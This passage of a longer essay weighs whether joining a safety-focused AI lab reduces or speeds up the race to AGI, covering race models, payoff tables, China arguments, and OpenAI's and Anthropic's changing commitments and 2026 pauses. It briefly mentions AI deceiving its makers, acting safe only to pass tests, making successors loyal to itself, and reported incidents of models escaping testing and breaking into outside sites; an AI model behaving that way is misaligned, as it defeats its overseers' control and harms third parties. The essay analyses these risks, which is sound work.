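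This plan could go wrong in several ways. The laboratory has to trust the copies before it has finished solving alignment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky describes how a misaligned AI might behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. An AI that helped to train its successors could also secretly make them loyal to itself. The laboratory's managers would also have to stop competing just when they were winning. Karnofsky admits in his *Playbook* that until AI is dangerous enough to threaten human existence, a company can nearly always argue that it must hurry now to do good later. Managers who have accepted that argument for years may find it hard to notice when it no longer applies.

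Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) stresses the benefit of access to powerful models for safety research. Some dangers, such as a model deceiving its makers, may appear only in systems of near-human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, which a weak model can't do well. Researchers need to see how well such methods work as models grow. Most of this work requires inspecting and retraining the model itself, which ordinary customers can't do.

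Anthropic admits that this research could speed up the technology it is trying to make safe, and that a model that passes very hard tests might be safe or might only be acting safe to pass them. It hopes to tell the difference through interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, but calls this "a big, risky bet".

A careful laboratory might also make its rivals safer. Karnofsky thinks companies are much more willing to copy a precaution that already works elsewhere than to invent one, especially if it is cheap and barely slows them down. His *Playbook* describes how a voluntary rule could spread. In his scenario, several leading companies promise not to release any model that could copy itself and survive on its own, unless they can show that it is secure and aligned. Companies that refuse get a worse reputation and have more trouble hiring.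 When governments eventually regulate AI, they hire the people who developed the rule and turn it into law.

Karnofsky expects such rules to be easy to evade at first, but thinks even a weak rule can change behaviour. He is more worried that a rule could slow law-abiding companies and let careless ones overtake them. The software researcher Andy Matuschak makes a more basic complaint in his notes on Anthropic's essay *Core views*. He points out that the essay never explains why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how the company's founders, funders and staff would resist their enormous incentives to speed up. Karnofsky's account of hiring and reputation partly answers the first point but doesn't address the second.

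Advice to governments is supposed to help most if alignment turns out to be nearly impossible. Anthropic writes that its job would then be to provide as much evidence as it can that nobody can make advanced AI safe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions prevent its development. A warning from a company that would lose billions if development stopped might persuade officials who ignore campaigners. But the potential loss also gives the company a reason to interpret unclear evidence as reassuring, and Anthropic expects signs that alignment is nearly impossible to be hard to spot.

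Finally, a careful developer could use aligned AI for defence. Karnofsky hopes that aligned systems will greatly outnumber dangerous ones, help to detect them, and make it easier for governments to monitor what everyone else is building. Unlike a pivotal act, this could involve many companies and countries and happen over years. It could fail if attack is much easier than defence, for instance if one dangerous system could design a pandemic that a thousand aligned ones couldn't stop. Karnofsky considers this plausible but doesn't expect it.

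Only some of these benefits require a company to be first. A company in third place can study powerful models, publish precautions that are easy to adopt and testify to legislators. Karnofsky suggests that a company could limit its effect on the race by never releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already have. Someone convinced mainly by the research benefits therefore has much more reason to want a careful company near the front than to want it to win.

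### How much can joining speed up the race?

A simple illustration, not taken from any of these writers, shows how to compare the benefits with the harm. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful developer is first, and *d* the chance if a rival is. Joining the careful developer raises its chance of being first by *w*, but adds *r* to the overall risk by speeding up the race.

If the careful developer would otherwise be first with probability *q*, the risk without joining is *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. With joining, it is (*q* + *w*)*c* + (1 − *q* − *w*)*d* + *r*. The change is *r* − *w*(*d* − *c*), so joining reduces the danger only if

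*w*(*d* − *c*) > *r*.

Suppose *w* = 0.2, *d* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2. The gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or four percentage points. If *r* is 0.01, joining lowers the overall risk by three points. If *r* is 0.05, joining raises it by one point, even though the laboratory is equally careful in both cases.

Mei's own estimates justify less added risk. She puts the danger at one in three for the present race and one in four with a careful leader, a difference of about eight points. With the same *w*, joining lowers the risk by only 1.7 points, so she should stay away if it also adds two. A *w* of 0.2 would suit somebody founding a major laboratory better than a new employee. But if an employee contributes a thousandth of what the laboratory does, the benefit and the harm of joining both shrink a thousandfold, so the answer is the same.

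By this formula, the expected gain also depends heavily on one's view of alignment. Anthropic describes three possibilities: safety is easy, it takes a lot of work, or it is essentially impossible. If it is easy, careless developers will probably be fine too, with a danger of perhaps 2% against 1% for a careful one. If it is impossible, the figures might be 95% and 93%. In either case, a *w* of 0.2 reduces the danger by less than half a percentage point. A careful developer makes a large difference only in the middle case, where the figures might be 40% and 20% and the gain is four points. Someone who found all three equally likely would expect a gain of about 1.5 points. Anthropic accepts that nobody should build very advanced AI if safety is impossible, so its version of the strategy is supposed to end in a halt if the evidence is bad enough.

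If rivals copy the laboratory's precautions, the danger falls even if a rival builds AGI first, and this might outweigh the effect of a faster race. A crowded race makes *r* smaller, because one more competitor hardly alters anyone's plans, but it makes *w* smaller for the same reason. The formula compares joining only with doing nothing. For someone who could instead do useful safety research elsewhere or help bring about a treaty, joining must also beat that alternative.

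### Racing to the Precipice

The quantity *r* is hard to measure, but a mathematical model gives some idea of what makes it large. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

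The winning team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.80, and neither knows its own skill or the other's. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.80 to it, so it gains about 0.008. Its AI also becomes one percentage point less likely to succeed, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety, and the other team reasons in the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.50,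 where the gain and the loss are equal.

At that point neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but with no risk of disaster, so its expected payoff would be 0.50.

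The table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger here because each team becomes less likely to win. The extra risk a team takes will therefore probably never matter to it, while a small advantage over the leading rival remains just as useful. More enmity raises the danger because it makes beating a rival to success more valuable. When two teams have no information about skill, halving the enmity between them removes the danger entirely.

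A team's precautions also depend on what it knows. A weak team that knows only its own skill can expect to win only if its rivals are weaker still, so it takes fewer precautions. In the two-team race with full enmity, a team with a skill of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. When every team's skill is public, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half. That supports the build-first hope of using a lead to improve safety, but it also means that public information about a close race encourages the leader to take fewer precautions.

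The paper suggests building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Keeping capabilities secret would sometimes help too, but it would make trust harder to build. In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the danger falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

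All the teams in the paper have the same motives, so it doesn't include the careful developer that the build-first strategy depends on. If one team in the two-team race with a 50% danger instead took full precautions whatever its rival did, the rival's best response would be a safety level of 0.82, partly because it would no longer have to cut corners to keep up. The careful team would win only a third of the time, but the danger would fall to 12%.

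If the careful team is instead a newcomer that joins the two ordinary ones, it wins less than 4% of the time and the danger stays at almost exactly 50%. If the newcomer is no more careful than the others, the danger rises to 67%. In this simple model, persuading an existing competitor to be careful reduces the danger far more than adding a careful competitor.

These numbers aren't forecasts. The newcomer might be much more skilled than the others, or the others might adopt its methods. Real companies also choose their precautions over many years, under pressure from regulators, customers and their own staff. But the comparison suggests that good intentions aren't enough for a new laboratory to help. It also has to win fairly often or change how the others behave, and it has to stay careful while trying to win.

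### Does anyone have to race?

The race in this model happens because competitors gain by cutting safety. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that even a selfish developer may not benefit from rushing to build AGI. She starts with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs one unit, and a country that builds alone takes everything its rival owns, worth ten units. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance that building destroys both sides.

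| What happens | Payoff with no danger | Payoff with a 50% danger | Payoff if doom is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If doom is certain, nobody has a reason to build, even if a rival is building. If the danger is 50%, each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Building is better if the rival builds (a payoff of −6 rather than −10), and holding back is better if the rival holds back (0 rather than −1). Neither side sacrifices anything if both hold back, but each needs to trust that the other sees the situation the same way.

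With Grace's payoffs, the game is of this second kind when the danger is between 45% and 90%, and an arms race when it is below 45%. She says she made the payoffs up and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of research. If the loss from a disaster were 100 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a danger of about 8%. So someone could consider AI fairly safe by the standards of this debate and still have a selfish reason not to start a race.

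The upper limit would remain at 90%, because in this game a rival's AI is just as dangerous whether or not you also build one. That assumption favours racing. If a second builder made the disaster more likely, as Ruth fears, it would sometimes be better not to build an AI even if a rival was building one.

Grace also describes a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of being first, but its safety research helps the rival half as much as it helps the player. Working only on safety is still the player's best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than trying to win without much safety of its own. This result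 challenges the build-first strategy, though it depends on the rival using the research. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that the case for going faster is far from obvious.

Grace has since looked for better analogies than an arms race. In a 2023 TIME article, she described a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint too. One side can at least win an arms race, but the winner of a race to build AI might be the AI. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) responds to the objection that companies plainly are racing. Cities might really compete to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, but doing so wouldn't be in any city's interest if the horses were full of soldiers.

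Grace and Karnofsky both reject the idea that rational self-interest forces reluctant competitors into a dangerous race. Karnofsky thinks the others race because they want to, and Grace thinks many of them may be making a mistake. If both are right, the important question is whether anyone can change their minds. Grace is hopeful, partly because nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers who answered her 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people how frightening the situation is and that it doesn't seem to have much effect.

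Grace doesn't think restraint requires a treaty signed by everyone. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic engineering of babies, mostly without formal agreements, although she thinks these technologies would make a country more competitive. People also avoid eating sand without a treaty, because they know it's a bad idea. These examples make restraint seem less unusual. But with AI, each improvement before the dangerous one is useful and profitable, and nobody knows exactly which one will be dangerous.

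### The argument from competition with China

Many people who accept that American companies could slow down together still object that China would carry on. Some who raise this objection aren't defending careful development. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell him "America Must Win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar warning about Chinese dominance in an essay against safety regulation. Transformer notes that this argument about China serves the companies, which is a reason to check it carefully, but it could still be true.

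Some supporters of building AGI first want democracies to stay ahead of autocracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Current Affairs quotes critically, argues that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and that Anthropic should therefore supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. Karnofsky says he wants the United States to stay ahead because he favours democratic government. On this view, China building AGI first could be a catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted.

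That concern can change the break-even calculation even if both sides are equally careful. Suppose that misalignment is 20% likely to cause a catastrophe whoever builds AGI first, and that a Chinese victory would add 20 percentage points for the danger of a permanent dictatorship. Then *c* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.4, as in the first example. A Chinese official who feared American domination could make the same calculation with the countries reversed, and each side would conclude that it had to hurry. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this is an argument for greater enmity, which makes disaster more likely.

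*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Amodei of ignoring this problem, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another, which responds in kind. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, warns that "us-versus-them" language gives China a reason to join a race. Grace adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. People in China have as much to lose from extinction as anyone else.

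Scott Alexander doubts that the winner's politics would matter as much as people assume. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that someone in control of a superintelligence would have no reason to put people in camps, since nobody could revolt, and that there would be enough resources for everyone to live as they liked. This isn't entirely reassuring, because rulers don't persecute people only out of fear. Still, his argument suggests that the difference between an American and a Chinese victory might be small compared with the difference between an aligned AGI and a misaligned one. Someone who believes that should be reluctant to give up much safety for a better chance of beating China.

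Karnofsky gives a more cooperative reason for wanting an American lead. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that the United States could offer a deal by saying that it was well ahead but worried about the danger. If the countries were level, either might be tempted to cheat on it, because a small advantage could win the race. He wouldn't want the United States to use its lead to crush everyone else, and he suggests aiming for a transition that leaves the balance of power roughly as it is.

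The bargaining argument depends on a lead that China can't easily take away. Karnofsky points out that if ten companies have similar models, protecting three of them very well against theft achieves little, because a state can steal from one of the others. An American company that builds more advanced models may then speed up China as well. China would also have to believe that the leading country meant to stop, which is hard when that country's companies and politicians talk about winning.

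A strong case for an American lead doesn't by itself justify another American laboratory. If the United States is already ahead, a new American competitor would mostly lower other American companies' chances of being first and would hardly change the danger of a Chinese victory. Mei would need to show that her laboratory is more careful than the American ones it might beat, or that the United States would fall behind without it.

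## Have the safety-minded laboratories done what the argument predicted?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent years trying some version of the build-first strategy, so people can now compare the argument with the laboratories' record. If the strategy works, careful founders should come to lead the field, give up speed or money when safety requires it, and make their rivals more careful. Someone like Ruth would instead expect each new laboratory to draw in more competitors and to abandon its promises once they became hard to keep.

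### What the founders said at the start

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg named AI as the biggest risk of the century, with an engineered disease a close second. Google bought the company in 2014.

By the next year, Sam Altman was worried that Google would reach AGI first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, includes his message to Elon Musk of 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". That is most of the build-first argument, although Altman didn't explain why Google would be more dangerous than anyone else.

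A month later he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He also planned to require the board's consent before the laboratory released anything that might endanger humanity, according to an email that OpenAI later published.

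OpenAI was racing from its first day. When it launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his researchers huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's or Facebook's spending. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. This is what *Racing to the Precipice* calls high enmity, which gives a team more reason to cut safety.

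Rationalists influenced OpenAI's founders mostly as writers and critics. None of Altman's five proposed governors was known as a rationalist, though one of them, Moskovitz, is a major funder of effective altruism. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex that questioned whether AI should be open. Someone sent it to Musk, who forwarded it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied within an hour. Sutskever granted that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research could help someone unscrupulous. He expected OpenAI to share less as it got closer to AGI, but thought sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

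Altman gave the rationalists more credit in a 2023 Twitter post, where he wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky was a well-known opponent of OpenAI's work.

Anthropic had the closest ties to the rationalists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has donated to MIRI, led its first investment round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky now works there, and its employees have spent years defending it on LessWrong. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to start it. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group believed models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them bigger wouldn't by itself give them good values.

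In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the company's purpose in more detail. He thinks the size of the danger depends on the choices AI developers make, so a company that made good choices and published its methods could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would be without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up everyone else.

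### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

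OpenAI used this promise to reassure people. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it alongside a cap on investors' returns as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives.

The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival's values are good enough and how close the rival is to AGI. If two laboratories had made the same promise and each honestly believed it would reach AGI a few months before the other, neither would have to stop. A company that didn't want to stop could also decide that its rival wasn't safety-conscious.

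By 2026 Anthropic was a plausible candidate for OpenAI's help, but the two companies were competing fiercely. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) describes how Anthropic refused that February to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February. The deal didn't break the Charter, because nobody had shown that Anthropic was about to build AGI, but it suggests how OpenAI might behave when a rival is penalised for setting limits.

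Altman (2026) published a new statement of OpenAI's aims, *Our principles*, in April. He expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is weaker than the Charter's because it has no trigger and no promise to stop competing. Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, so it's unclear whether the old promise applies. Altman promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the clause in his statement.

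OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that in 2024 the company cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connected the removal with OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. The removal is weak evidence about what engineers do, and Altman's principles still call for safe systems and more work on alignment.

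### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. It called each set of protections an AI Safety Level, or ASL. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards.

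Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. But the policy had always included an exception, and Anthropic had widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traced the changes.

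| Version | In force from | If Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models | How competitors could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
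| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause | Anthropic would adopt stronger safeguards if rivals did, or if it had a clear lead |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. First, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear signal to other companies and governments, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

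Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason, more to do with honesty, in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the old requirements by then would have meant pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Assessors therefore felt enormous pressure to find that the models hadn't crossed a threshold. Karnofsky doesn't think the assessors made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked the pressure.

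This is a good objection to the old policy, because staff have a strong reason to explain away a warning sign if acknowledging it means a long shutdown. But it's also an admission that a company founded on caution found it hard to judge its own products impartially, which is what critics of the build-first strategy had feared.

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with more disclosure. Anthropic promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public but nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost was similar. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They pointed out that Anthropic would still largely be evaluating its own work, and that its own reasoning implied it should push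 harder for regulation.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky says he never considered the policy a promise to stop alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. Several rationalists remember a much firmer promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company couldn't back out of. When he asked about an earlier assurance that Anthropic wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, they told him that it was vague and that he should hold the company to the policy instead.

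The blogger Mowshowitz collected some of the written evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the policy's early days, a reader complained that it didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the reader of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that Anthropic was always free to change them. Habryka answered that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can cancel the commitment whenever it likes.

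Karnofsky asked for more specific evidence of who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of those promises. One commenter said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic dropped that idea, then gave the policy as the reason others shouldn't worry, and later dropped the policy too.

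Anthropic did act on the earlier assurance for a while. As it explained in its essay on its core views, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race accelerated anyway. Supporters of building first can take this as evidence that one company's restraint achieves little, while critics can take it as evidence that even a company willing to hold back soon joins the race. By April 2026, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models were clearly at the frontier.

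Anthropic's defenders can reasonably argue that it didn't break its own rule, since it had reserved the right to revise the policy. But version 3.0 went well beyond the exception in version 2.0, which applied only if a rival had already reached a dangerous threshold or was about to. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic is now allowed to cross one first. Someone who relied on the old pledge could fairly feel misled, even if the new policy is wiser.

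Most of the critics don't think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, though he would like the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. His complaint is about trust, which matters to the build-first argument. Mei joined her laboratory because she expects a careful leader to make the race less dangerous. If part of that reduction in danger depended on the leader being willing to stop, she should now expect a smaller reduction.

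One commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned how much Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain when Anthropic sold shares to the public. This conflict of interest doesn't refute Karnofsky's arguments, but it gives outsiders a reason to prefer commitments that they can check. Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy, asked people only to notice that he had been right to call it empty.

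### What the rivals copied

The best evidence for the build-first strategy is that other companies copied Anthropic. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. By 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since passed rules that require frontier developers to publish them. In his *Playbook*, Karnofsky imagined a similar process, in which a voluntary rule spreads and then becomes law.

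The laws mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk. Karnofsky accepts that nobody has come close to passing a law that requires ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions. He also doubts that any frontier company would stop for long on its own because of such a policy.

Karnofsky believes the policy did change Anthropic's own models, making them much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers developed new filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy, and people in many departments had to make them work in products. Some other companies have since introduced similar filters. Karnofsky isn't sure this goal deserved so much effort, but he thinks Anthropic wouldn't have achieved it without something like the policy.

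Goals without a pledge to pause can also produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in those filters, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses, and Anthropic itself judged that it did.

Amodei says he also tries to influence rivals by asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in. He also thinks Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better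 safety and one towards superintelligence. That's a bad trade if, as he believes, even the best safety practices are far from good enough.

Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for the frameworks. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, before he joined the company. If Anthropic hadn't adopted one first, METR might have persuaded OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do so, though perhaps more slowly without a competitor for them to keep up with.

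The effort also used up people and money that could have gone elsewhere. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka guessed that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had moved to plans built on testing models and attaching conditions to the results. He would have preferred to tell governments directly that AI was moving too fast. Another participant thought he was overstating the share, because much of the field had kept working on misalignment. Karnofsky, by contrast, argued that governments had shown so little interest in even a conditional slowdown over those years that campaigns for an immediate pause had lost even more credibility.

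### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

In 2026 the laboratories' own systems began to cause the kind of trouble their founders had warned about. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July that models took forbidden or unplanned actions during testing, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Some models got onto the internet and broke into outside sites, so far without serious consequences. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

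These incidents are some evidence against the claim that careful developers are much safer than others, because companies with very different reputations had similar failures. The number of incidents each company reported is a poor basis for ranking them, though, because a laboratory that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will seem less safe than one that doesn't monitor them.

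The companies also made some sacrifices to slow down. OpenAI halted training runs, and in September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. In August Anthropic announced that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, until January. It moved technical staff to safety and security work, and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, to keep people involved when AI helps to build its successors. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any particular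 danger, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

The pause is better evidence than a promise would be because Anthropic had sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier. The company's value had reached $2 trillion on the first day before falling to around $1.3 trillion, and Amodei called the delays costly. When Mowshowitz criticised version 3.0 in April, he said he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks may be too short to count. But the company did slow down nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view that it can act carefully without one. The pause is also consistent with the critics' view, because Anthropic alone decides how long it lasts.

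### Comparing the record with a world nobody can see

Amodei claims that the risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe a world in which he stayed at OpenAI. OpenAI might have been more careful in that world because its most worried employees never left, or less careful because it had no rival to pressure it into publishing a safety framework. Google might have released its language models several years later than it did, or only a little later.

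The lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no help in judging the argument, because the argument is about AGI, and even people who consider the strategy disastrous mostly expected the worst danger to come later.

Other facts can still change someone's estimate, to the extent that they were more likely under one view than the other. Suppose Ruth and Mei both start with a 50% estimate that these companies have made the world safer. They agree that rivals had an 80% chance of adopting safety frameworks if the strategy works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, since public pressure might have produced the frameworks anyway. Because adoption is twice as likely if the strategy works, learning that rivals adopted the frameworks raises both women's estimates to 67%.

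Then Anthropic drops its pledge to pause. Mei and Ruth both think this was 80% likely if the strategy is a failure. Mei thinks it was 60% likely even if the strategy works, because a careful company might well abandon a badly designed rule, so her confidence in the strategy falls only to 60%. Ruth thinks a careful company would have kept its word, so she puts that likelihood at 20% and her confidence falls to 33%. These numbers are invented, but in the real dispute about version 3.0, people who agree on every event in the policy's history similarly disagree about what a trustworthy company would have done.

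The spread of competitors should probably lower both women's estimates. Altman wanted to start OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first. People who had worked on safety at OpenAI then left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Each founder could believe that their own laboratory would be the careful one, and the result was several well-funded companies racing one another. Google would have been a strong competitor in any case, so the founders aren't responsible for the whole race. But OpenAI, which began by bidding against DeepMind for researchers and later released ChatGPT, very likely sped it up.

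Safeguards that other companies copied should raise the estimate, especially expensive ones that a company had little commercial reason to invent, such as the filters against biological weapons. Costly pauses should raise it too, and they would be stronger evidence if they lasted longer or if rivals used the time to pull ahead. OpenAI's halts are weaker evidence than Anthropic's November delay, because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another business, which gave it ordinary legal and commercial reasons to stop.

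Anthropic's risk reports could provide a better test. Its new policy removes the automatic penalty for admitting that a model is dangerous, so assessors should find it easier to be honest. If the company reports that its own models pose an unacceptably high risk and holds them back while a competitor carries on, even Ruth would have to think more highly of the strategy. But if it releases them despite such a report, Mei will have lost much of her reason for working there.

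## What do supporters of a pause or ban want to happen afterwards?

Anthropic will end its November delay when it decides it has made enough progress. Most campaigners for a pause want somebody other than the companies to make that decision. They have proposed very different tests for ending a halt, and different uses for the time.

### Six proposals

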